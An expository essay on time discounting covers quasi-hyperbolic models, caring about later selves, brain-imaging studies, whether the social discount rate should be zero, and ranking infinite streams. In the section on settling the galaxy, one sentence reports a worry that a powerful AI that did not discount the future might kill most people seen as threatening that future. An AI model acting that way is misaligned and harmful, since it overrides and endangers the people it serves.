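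In the β–δ model, which Laibson popularized as a description of individual choice, well-being now has a weight of 1 and well-being t periods away has a weight of βδ^t. The factor β, usually less than one, reduces the weight of all future well-being by the same proportion. The model is an extreme kind of mixture of discount rates, in which a share β of the weight is discounted at an ordinary rate, −ln δ, and the rest at a rate so high that only the present counts.

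In Laibson's example, exercise brings an immediate loss of 6 points and a later gain of 8, with β = ½ and δ = 1. Exercising today is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2 points, so the agent does not exercise. Exercising tomorrow is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1 point, so she plans to do it then. Tomorrow she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. If she is naive, she may join a gym expecting to go and never do so, whereas an agent who foresees the delays doesn't join.

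Foresight can prevent a long delay. Suppose an agent gives future costs half the weight of present ones, and must finish a project by period 10 that costs (3/2)^t points in period t. If she is naive, she always expects to do it in the next period, at a cost that feels like ½ × 3/2 = ¾ of the cost of doing it now. She therefore waits until the deadline, when it costs 58 points. If she foresees her own behaviour, she knows that in period 9 she would put the project off until period 10. Waiting in period 8 would therefore mean a delay of two periods, at a cost that feels like ½ × (3/2)² = 1.125 times the present cost, so she would do it in period 8. The same reasoning applies to every earlier even period, so she does it in period 0 for 1 point.

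Present bias can be hard to detect in savings. Laibson calculates that a saver with β = ⅔ and δ = 0.99 keeps her wealth steady at an interest rate of about 1.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if β were 1. Most of what she saves today will remain saved tomorrow, so she is mainly trading one future date against another, and β affects both equally. An economist who fitted a single rate to her savings would get 1.5 per cent and miss that she discounts the next period by a third.

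The model fits the evidence on work and snacks better than a single rate does. But a single β for every reward cannot explain why people discount small sums more than large ones. Laibson also notes that people rarely buy commitments for their own sake, although an agent who foresees her lapses should often want to. He suggests this is because commitments are costly, flexibility is valuable and many people are partly naive.

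### Caring about later selves

Perhaps people care about their overall well-being at each later date, which includes their concern at that date for what comes after. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002) worked out what this implies in *Discounting and Future Selves*. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.4^t to the overall well-being of her self t periods away. A pleasure one period away counts 0.4. A pleasure two periods away counts 0.16 directly, and another 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 because her next self will care about it too. Its total weight is 0.32, and the weight after three periods is 0.256. These weights equal ½ × 0.8^t, which is the β–δ model with β = ½.

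Exponential discounting corresponds to caring directly only about well-being now and the overall well-being of the next self. The more distant future matters only because each self cares about the next one.

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that an agent who truly looks ahead must care directly about her overall well-being at all later dates, and prove that this makes her time-inconsistent. In their version of the β–δ model, β = γ/(1 + γ), where γ measures how vividly she imagines her future well-being. Present bias could therefore be reduced by making the future more vivid, perhaps through an advertising campaign about smoking. She may also want to get a colonoscopy over with and save a party for later, because a good event in the future raises her well-being at every earlier date.

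Their claim that exponential discounting is logically inconsistent is less convincing. An agent who discounts exponentially can care about how well things go at each date without also counting her later selves' concern for the future. If looking forward to a trip makes next week better, the signal w(t) can include that pleasure. Also adding the later self's whole discounted total would count the trip twice.

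### One system or two in the brain

In 2004 Samuel McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for the two parts of the β–δ model in the brain. They scanned people who were choosing between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones. Some regions linked to emotion and reward were more active when a sum was available immediately. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delay, and were relatively more active when people chose the later sum. The researchers concluded that separate systems value immediate and delayed rewards.

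Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) offered people $20 now or a larger sum later and estimated each person's discount function from these choices. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose with the value the person placed on the delayed sum. The 2004 study had assigned these regions to the impatient system, yet they responded to rewards months away. People usually value an immediate sum more than a delayed one, so the 2004 result may have reflected the higher value of immediate rewards rather than a separate system for valuing them.

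Kable and Glimcher's interpretation explains both sets of results more simply, though it does not rule out a separate role for the prefrontal cortex in self-control. Choices alone cannot show whether there are one or two systems, because two systems with different rates would make the same choices as one system that used the average of their weights. The mouse dopamine neurons show that cells of a single type can have different discount rates. Both human studies used money, and it is hard to infer a discount rate for well-being from payments.

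### When the rewards change the weights

A mixture of rates still gives every delay a fixed weight, so it cannot explain why people discount $15 more steeply than $3,000. *Constrained Optimal Discounting* (Noor and Takeoka, 2026) models an agent who can increase the weight on a later period by imagining it. Imagining takes effort, and her total effort is limited. Larger rewards justify more effort, so she discounts them less.

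For example, suppose that giving a later period a weight of d takes 200d² units of effort, that she has 50 units, and that a dollar is worth a point. She can give a single later payment of $300 a weight of 0.5, so it is worth 150 points and she prefers it to $100 now. Suppose both options then also include $200 next period. She now has to divide her effort between the $300 and the $200, and the best weights are about 0.42 and 0.28 respectively, which make the two payments worth about 180 points together. The other option is worth 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 200 points, so she switches to it. This violates separability, because the same $200 was added to both options. Noor and Takeoka also suggest that people become more patient with age because they have fewer years left to imagine.

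Wang (2026), in *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, assumes that people pay more attention to larger rewards, and that attention to one reward leaves less for the others. The weight on a reward with utility u(s_t) in period t is

d_t e^(u(s_t)/λ) / (the sum of the same expression over all periods),

where d_t is an ordinary exponential weight and λ measures how costly it is to shift attention. Take λ = 2, a discount factor of 0.9, and rewards of 3 points now and 2 points next period. The weights are 0.65 and 0.35. If the later reward rises to 8 points, its weight rises to 0.92 and the weight on the 3 points falls to 0.08, although they are still available immediately.

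Adding a small reward can make the whole sequence less attractive. In this model, the original two rewards are worth 2.65, but adding 0.1 points in a third period reduces the total value to 2.37 because it draws attention away from the first two. An exponential agent would always accept the extra reward. Wang cites experiments in which people value a sequence less when a small reward is added, and an eye-tracking study in which attention affected choices between earlier and later rewards. However, most of the attention studies used single rewards, so they do not test how people divide their attention over a sequence.

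## Whether the discount rate should be zero

People discount future well-being, but that does not show they have good reason to. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from an impartial standpoint, a person's happiness is worth the same whenever they live. Ramsey agreed, and blamed discounting on a weak imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) says that economists have mostly favoured a positive rate for well-being and philosophers a rate of zero, though it calls this a wild generalisation.

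In *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen repeats an example he devised with the philosopher Derek Parfit. You have just turned 21 and learn that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert. At any positive discount rate, a long enough delay makes her dessert worth more than your life. At 5 per cent a year, compounded, one death 200 years from now counts as much as 131.5 deaths 300 years from now.

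Cowen also imagines astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return to Earth millions of years later, having hardly aged. Someone who discounts well-being by Earth time has almost no reason to give them enough fuel for a safe landing.

### One person's life

These examples involve different people. Within one life, the case for a zero rate is that a toothache at 70 will hurt as much as the same toothache at 30, and the same person will have it. There are two main replies.

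One argument for a positive discount rate is that concern for the present is part of what a person values. Someone who wants her steak dinner tonight rather than next week need not be mistaken about any fact, and if she discounts exponentially, her plans are consistent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz asked why we should respect people's preferences between goods but not between dates. Solberg, Barra and Robberstad (2020), in *Bør vi diskontere fremtidige helsegevinster?*, a Norwegian article on discounting health, cite Amartya Sen's objection that deprived people's preferences can be a poor guide to what would be good for them, because they may lower their desires to what seems feasible.

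The other reply comes from Parfit's own *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which argues that the memories, intentions and character traits linking a person to her later selves weaken over the years. A woman of 30 may then have less reason to care about herself at 80 than at 31. This would justify weighting her future well-being by the strength of those links, which need not decline exponentially. If she changes a great deal in her thirties and very little afterwards, the weight should fall steeply and then level off. Parfit did not think that weak links excuse recklessness, and suggested that we judge great imprudence as we judge harm to other people.

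Neither reply carries over easily to later generations. Cowen points out that our unborn great-great-grandchildren are not waiting impatiently for their benefits. A stranger born in 2100 is also no less connected to us than one born in 2090, since neither is a later self of ours. Ramsey may also have treated a person's own future differently from that of later generations. He seemed to accept discounting in an after-dinner talk before his 1928 paper. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, favours the explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal rate, while the paper was about the rate for public decisions.

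### Sacrifice for later generations

The main practical objection to a zero rate for society is that it may demand too much of people alive now. Suppose investment always earns a return r. Under the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at (r − ρ)/θ, where θ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. Wealth must grow at the same rate, so the share of income to save is (r − ρ)/(θr). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this formula to the values three economists used in their work on climate change, with a return of 5 per cent a year.

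| Economist | ρ, per year | θ | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| William Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

Requiring a society to save 98 per cent of its income is absurd, particularly since the formula gives the same share however poor the society is. But the table does not show that a zero discount rate causes this result. Cline uses a lower rate than Stern, yet his parameters require less saving because his higher θ gives more weight to the fact that later generations will be richer. With ρ at zero and θ at 3, the required share is a third. The model also assumes that the return never falls, however much people invest.

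Positive rates can have bad results too. In a simple economy that depends on an exhaustible resource, a positive rate makes consumption decline toward zero in the long run, while a zero rate lets it grow indefinitely. These results support Koopmans's conclusion that it is foolish to fix the rate before checking what it does to each generation.

Even if morality allows us to favour ourselves, that does not imply exponential discounting. A generation that gives itself twice the weight of every later generation still has no reason to prefer people born in 2200 to people born in 2300, as exponential discounting would require.

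Market interest rates do not settle the matter either, because future people cannot trade in today's markets. Cowen discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Broome, in which a trust fund borrows against future people's earnings and bids for or against current policies on their behalf. Future people would presumably get more than they do now. However, we would need a discount rate to work out how much the fund could borrow, and the experiment was supposed to provide that rate.

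### Comparing endless streams without discounting

At a discount rate of zero, the total of an endless stream of well-being can diverge. Suppose a village expects to last for ever and has a steady well-being of 5 points a day. Digging a well would subtract 10 points from each of the first ten days and add 1 point to every day after that. As ρ approaches zero, the discounted totals with and without the well both grow without limit, so we need another way to compare the two choices.

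The first repair is the overtaking criterion, which the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965. Under this criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some date on, its undiscounted running total is never lower. If the village digs, its running total is 100 points behind what it would have been without digging after ten days, but catches up on day 110 and stays ahead, so the village should dig.

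The second repair is the long-run average, which, where it exists, is the limit of the normalised total ρU(ρ) as ρ goes to zero. Without the well, ρU(ρ) is 5 at every rate. With the well, it is 5.79 at a half-life of one year and 5.99 at thirty years, and it approaches 6. The average therefore also favours digging. But it would still be 6 if digging took ten thousand years, because a finite period has no effect on the long-run average.

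The third repair is named after the statistician David Blackwell, who studied it in 1962. Blackwell's rule is to choose the action that is best at every sufficiently small positive rate. If two actions have a lowest break-even rate, this means choosing the one that is better below that rate.

Take two streams, with one entry per day:

- A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...
- B: 0.6, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...

A and B both average half a point a day. The running total of A minus B alternates between 0.4 and −0.6, so the overtaking criterion cannot rank them. With a daily discount factor of δ, A's discounted total minus B's is 1/(1 + δ) − 0.6, which is positive when δ is below ⅔ and negative when it is above. Blackwell's rule picks B because B has the higher discounted total for every δ between ⅔ and 1.

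| Daily factor δ | Total of A | Total of B | Normalised A | Normalised B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 1.267 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| ⅔ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 5.263 | 5.337 | 0.526 | 0.534 |
| 0.99 | 50.251 | 50.349 | 0.5025 | 0.5035 |

The normalised totals, which are the totals multiplied by (1 − δ), converge on the same average, but the gap between the unnormalised totals approaches 0.1 point in B's favour.

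Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, study a criterion closely related to Blackwell's rule but based on the limit of this gap. They use a principle of compensation to explain examples of this kind. Stream B is stream A postponed by a day, with 0.6 points as compensation for the wait. Postponing a stream by a day multiplies its total by δ. The loss is therefore (1 − δ) times the total, and it approaches the stream's average as δ approaches 1. Stream A's average is 0.5, so 0.6 is more than enough. If the compensation were exactly 0.5, their criterion would rank the streams equally, while Blackwell's rule would rank A higher because A has a slightly larger total at every positive discount rate.

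Blackwell showed that a best policy under his rule exists if there are finitely many situations and actions. The discounted total of any fixed policy is then a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Two different ratios can be equal at only finitely many values of δ, so the ranking of their policies stops changing once δ is close enough to 1.

Outside such settings, the ranking of two streams may keep changing as the discount rate falls towards zero. Jonsson and Voorneveld describe a stream that gives 1 point a day except during increasingly long gaps, such as days 6 to 11, 24 to 47 and 120 to 239. As the rate falls, the stream's normalised total keeps swinging between about 0.75 and 1. It breaks even with a steady 0.9 points a day at infinitely many rates, and neither Blackwell's rule nor Jonsson and Voorneveld's criterion can rank the two.

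*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports a later result by Jonsson that the criterion can compare any two streams produced by an endless series of choices among finitely many options. That is too broad, because an agent who chooses between 0 and 1 each day could produce the stream with the gaps. The result holds for agents who follow a fixed rule in a world with finitely many situations.

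Suppose we want to treat all dates equally, so that swapping the well-being of any two dates makes no difference, and we also want any improvement at a single date to count as an improvement overall. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, call these two demands incompatible. More exactly, according to Jonsson and Voorneveld, complete rankings that meet both demands exist, but nobody can write down such a ranking explicitly or represent it with a numerical score. An undiscounted agent who wants a usable rule must therefore leave some pairs of streams unranked. The discounted total ranks every pair of bounded streams, but it treats dates unequally.

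### Always waiting for something better

An agent who does not discount may have no best option, even when she can compare any two of them. Suppose a woman who will live forever owns a bottle of wine. Opening it today would give her 10 points, and each year of waiting adds 1 point. Without discounting, opening it in any given year is better than opening it the year before. If she always waits another year, she never drinks the wine and gets nothing, which is worse than opening it on any date.

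None of the three repairs helps. Under the overtaking criterion, opening the bottle on any date is worse than opening it on the next. The long-run average is zero for every plan, including never opening the bottle. Under Blackwell's rule, whatever the wine's age, waiting another year is better if the discount rate is small enough. Blackwell's guarantee does not apply because there are infinitely many situations, one for each age of the wine.

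With a positive discount rate, she maximises (10 + t)e^(−ρt), so the best time to open the bottle is t = 1/ρ − 10 years, or today if that is negative. If the weight she gives to well-being halves with every thirty years of delay, she opens the bottle after 33 years. A risk of losing the wine has the same effect as discounting. If she does not otherwise discount, but the bottle has a constant 5 per cent yearly hazard of breaking, she opens it after ten years.

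Discounting does not always solve the problem, though. If the pleasure grew by 3 per cent a year, the same woman would still wait for ever, because her half-life of thirty years implies a discount rate of only 2.3 per cent.

The mathematician David Gale found a similar difficulty in dividing a cake among infinitely many generations. Without discounting, any unequal division can be improved by evening it out, but the only equal division gives everyone nothing, so no division is best.

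A version of the problem also arises in health policy when a government discounts costs and benefits at different rates. According to Solberg and colleagues, Russia has long discounted costs at 5 per cent a year but has not discounted health gains. Suppose a programme costs £1 million and saves 100 years of life. If the government puts it off for 14 years, the present value of the cost falls to about £505,000, while the gain still counts as 100 years. The programme therefore looks better the longer the government delays it. Using the same rate for both removes this effect, because delay then reduces the cost and the benefit by the same proportion.

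The choice of a common rate still matters a great deal. The Global Burden of Disease Study measures the health lost to disease and early death. Solberg and colleagues report that it counted a newborn's death as a loss of 32 healthy years when it discounted at 3 per cent, and 86 after it stopped discounting.

### The dispute over settling the galaxy

In *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, another LessWrong post, Phil Goetz argued that an exponential discounter has almost no reason to care about the distant future, even if it could settle the whole galaxy. He imagined expansion from the galaxy's centre at the speed of light, with well-being proportional to the number of stars reached. In a flat galaxy, that number grows at first roughly as t². Goetz let the discount weight halve every ten years, because investments double in about that time. The discounted total is then a constant times

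∫₀^∞ t²e^(−at) dt = 2/a³,

where a = ln 2/10, or 0.0693 per year. This comes to about 6,006. Integrating by parts twice shows that the part after year T is

e^(−aT)(T²/a + 2T/a² + 2/a³),

which for T = 10 is about 5,805. Goetz took this figure for the first ten years and concluded that everything later makes up only 3.3 per cent of the total. In fact the first ten years make up 3.3 per cent, and everything later makes up 96.7 per cent.

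His argument still holds over a longer period. Half of the total comes after year 39, but only 3 per cent comes after year 100, and about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ after year 1,000. He also considered minds that experience a hundred years in each calendar year and discount by experienced time. For them, the first ten calendar years do make up nearly all of the total.

Replacing t² with a higher power would not change the pattern. Every ten years, the weight halves while tⁿ grows by a factor of (1 + 10/t)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as t increases. The product of t² and the weight falls by 40 per cent between years 100 and 110, when t² grows by 21 per cent, and by 49 per cent between years 1,000 and 1,010, when t² grows by only 2 per cent. For any power n, the total is n!/aⁿ⁺¹, which is finite.

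Exponential growth does not slow down in this way, so it can offset the weight. If well-being doubled every ten years while the weight halved, every decade would count equally. Goetz accepted this exception after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested it, but such growth would need a loophole in physics, since expansion at the speed of light gives only polynomial growth.

Several commenters saw the result as an argument against exponential discounting. Goetz replied that other discount functions lead to preference reversals. That is a reason to avoid hyperbolic discounting, but not a zero rate, which doesn't cause reversals either. He objected that with a zero rate, the distant future would outweigh everyone alive. He worried that a powerful AI that didn't discount the future might kill most people if they seemed to threaten that future, which is the problem of extreme sacrifice with much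 higher stakes.

In the best reply in the discussion, a commenter addressed the ten-year half-life by describing two kinds of investor. One cares less about later events in themselves. The other wants to buy something in the distant future and compares investments by their returns only because money can grow in the meantime. Both make the same trades today, so we can't tell from their trades how much each cares about the future. Goetz's figure is a rate for money, and the rate for well-being may be far lower. At 0.1 per cent a year, half of the total in his model comes more than about 2,700 years from now.

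### Discounting only for extinction

The Stern Review discounted well-being at a rate of 0.1 per cent. It treated all generations as equally important and discounted only for the chance that later ones will never exist. Sidgwick had already allowed for a discount of this kind, since he thought posterity's interests matter as much as ours except that our effects on them are less certain. If the risk of extinction is the same each year, the weight on future well-being declines exponentially.

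In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (2020), Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern defend weighting each generation by its probability of existing. They begin with an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming each person in society and so wants the highest average well-being. This fails with infinitely many generations, because infinitely many equal chances cannot add up to one. The authors therefore give the observer the same chance of becoming each person, conditional on that person's generation existing. A generation half as likely to exist as another then gets half the weight.

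They give three conditions that make the expected total well defined:

1. Each person's well-being has an upper and a lower limit.
2. A person who never exists counts as zero.
3. Extinction is likely enough, and population growth slow enough, for the expected number of people who will ever live to be finite.

For example, with 130 million births a year and a hazard of 0.1 per cent, the expected number of future births is 130 billion. It is 260 billion if births grow by 0.05 per cent a year, and infinite if they grow by 0.1 per cent or more.

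This makes the discount rate depend on evidence about risk. A yearly hazard of 0.1 per cent implies a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Nordhaus's 3 per cent would imply a 95 per cent chance, so it cannot be a discount for extinction alone. Chichilnisky and colleagues include in the rate only background risks that people can barely affect, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and the ageing of the sun. If a policy changes the chance of extinction, that change should count as one of the policy's effects.

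The position avoids treating people as less important because of when they are born, and under the three conditions it also avoids infinite totals. It still leaves the problem of sacrifice, since Stern's rate produced the saving share of 98 per cent.

Graciela Chichilnisky had earlier raised a different objection, that any discounted total gives the present a kind of dictatorship. If well-being stays within fixed limits and one stream has a strictly higher discounted total than another, changes to either stream beyond some distant date cannot reverse the ranking. The 2020 paper proposes a mixed criterion under which neither the present nor the far future always determines the ranking. For instance, the criterion could give half the weight to the normalised discounted total and half to the long-run average. But an agent who reapplied that mixture at every date would break her plans, for the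 same reason as other agents who mix discount rates.

### Discounting the past

Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, base their argument for a lower rate on people's own preferences. Most people would rather have done an unpleasant task last week than have to do it tonight, so they seem to discount the past as well as the future. An exponential discounter whose ranking of whole lives never changed would have to weight the past more than the present, so at 30 she would care more about an apple she ate at three than about one she could eat today.

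If people discount the past as well as the future, their views change as they age. A woman may be glad at 30 to spend rather than save, and may regret it at 70. Caplin and Leahy treat her selves at different dates as separate individuals and argue that a government should take all of them into account. A policy that maximises her discounted total today reflects only the preferences of her present self.

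Suppose a person lives through two periods, and her first self gives the second period a weight of 0.9. If a planner adds the two selves' totals with equal weight, the result depends on how much weight her second self gives to the first period.

| Second self's weight on period 1 | Planner's weight on period 1 | Planner's weight on period 2 | Planner's discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 2.11 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
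| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

In the first row, her two selves agree about her whole life, and the planner discounts as she does. In the second, she discounts the past as steeply as the future, and the planner does not discount. In the third, she ignores the past, and the planner cares more about the later period than the earlier one, which amounts to a negative discount rate.

The argument supports a discount rate lower than her own, but it would support a rate of zero only by coincidence. If there are three periods and she multiplies well-being by 0.9 for each period of distance into the past or future, the planner's weights are 2.71, 2.8 and 2.71. The middle period gets the most weight because it is at most one period away from each of her three selves. The result also depends on counting her later wishes about her past, such as her wishes at 70 about how she spent her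 thirties, which she can no longer change. Someone who thinks that only her wishes about the present and future matter can consistently reject the argument.
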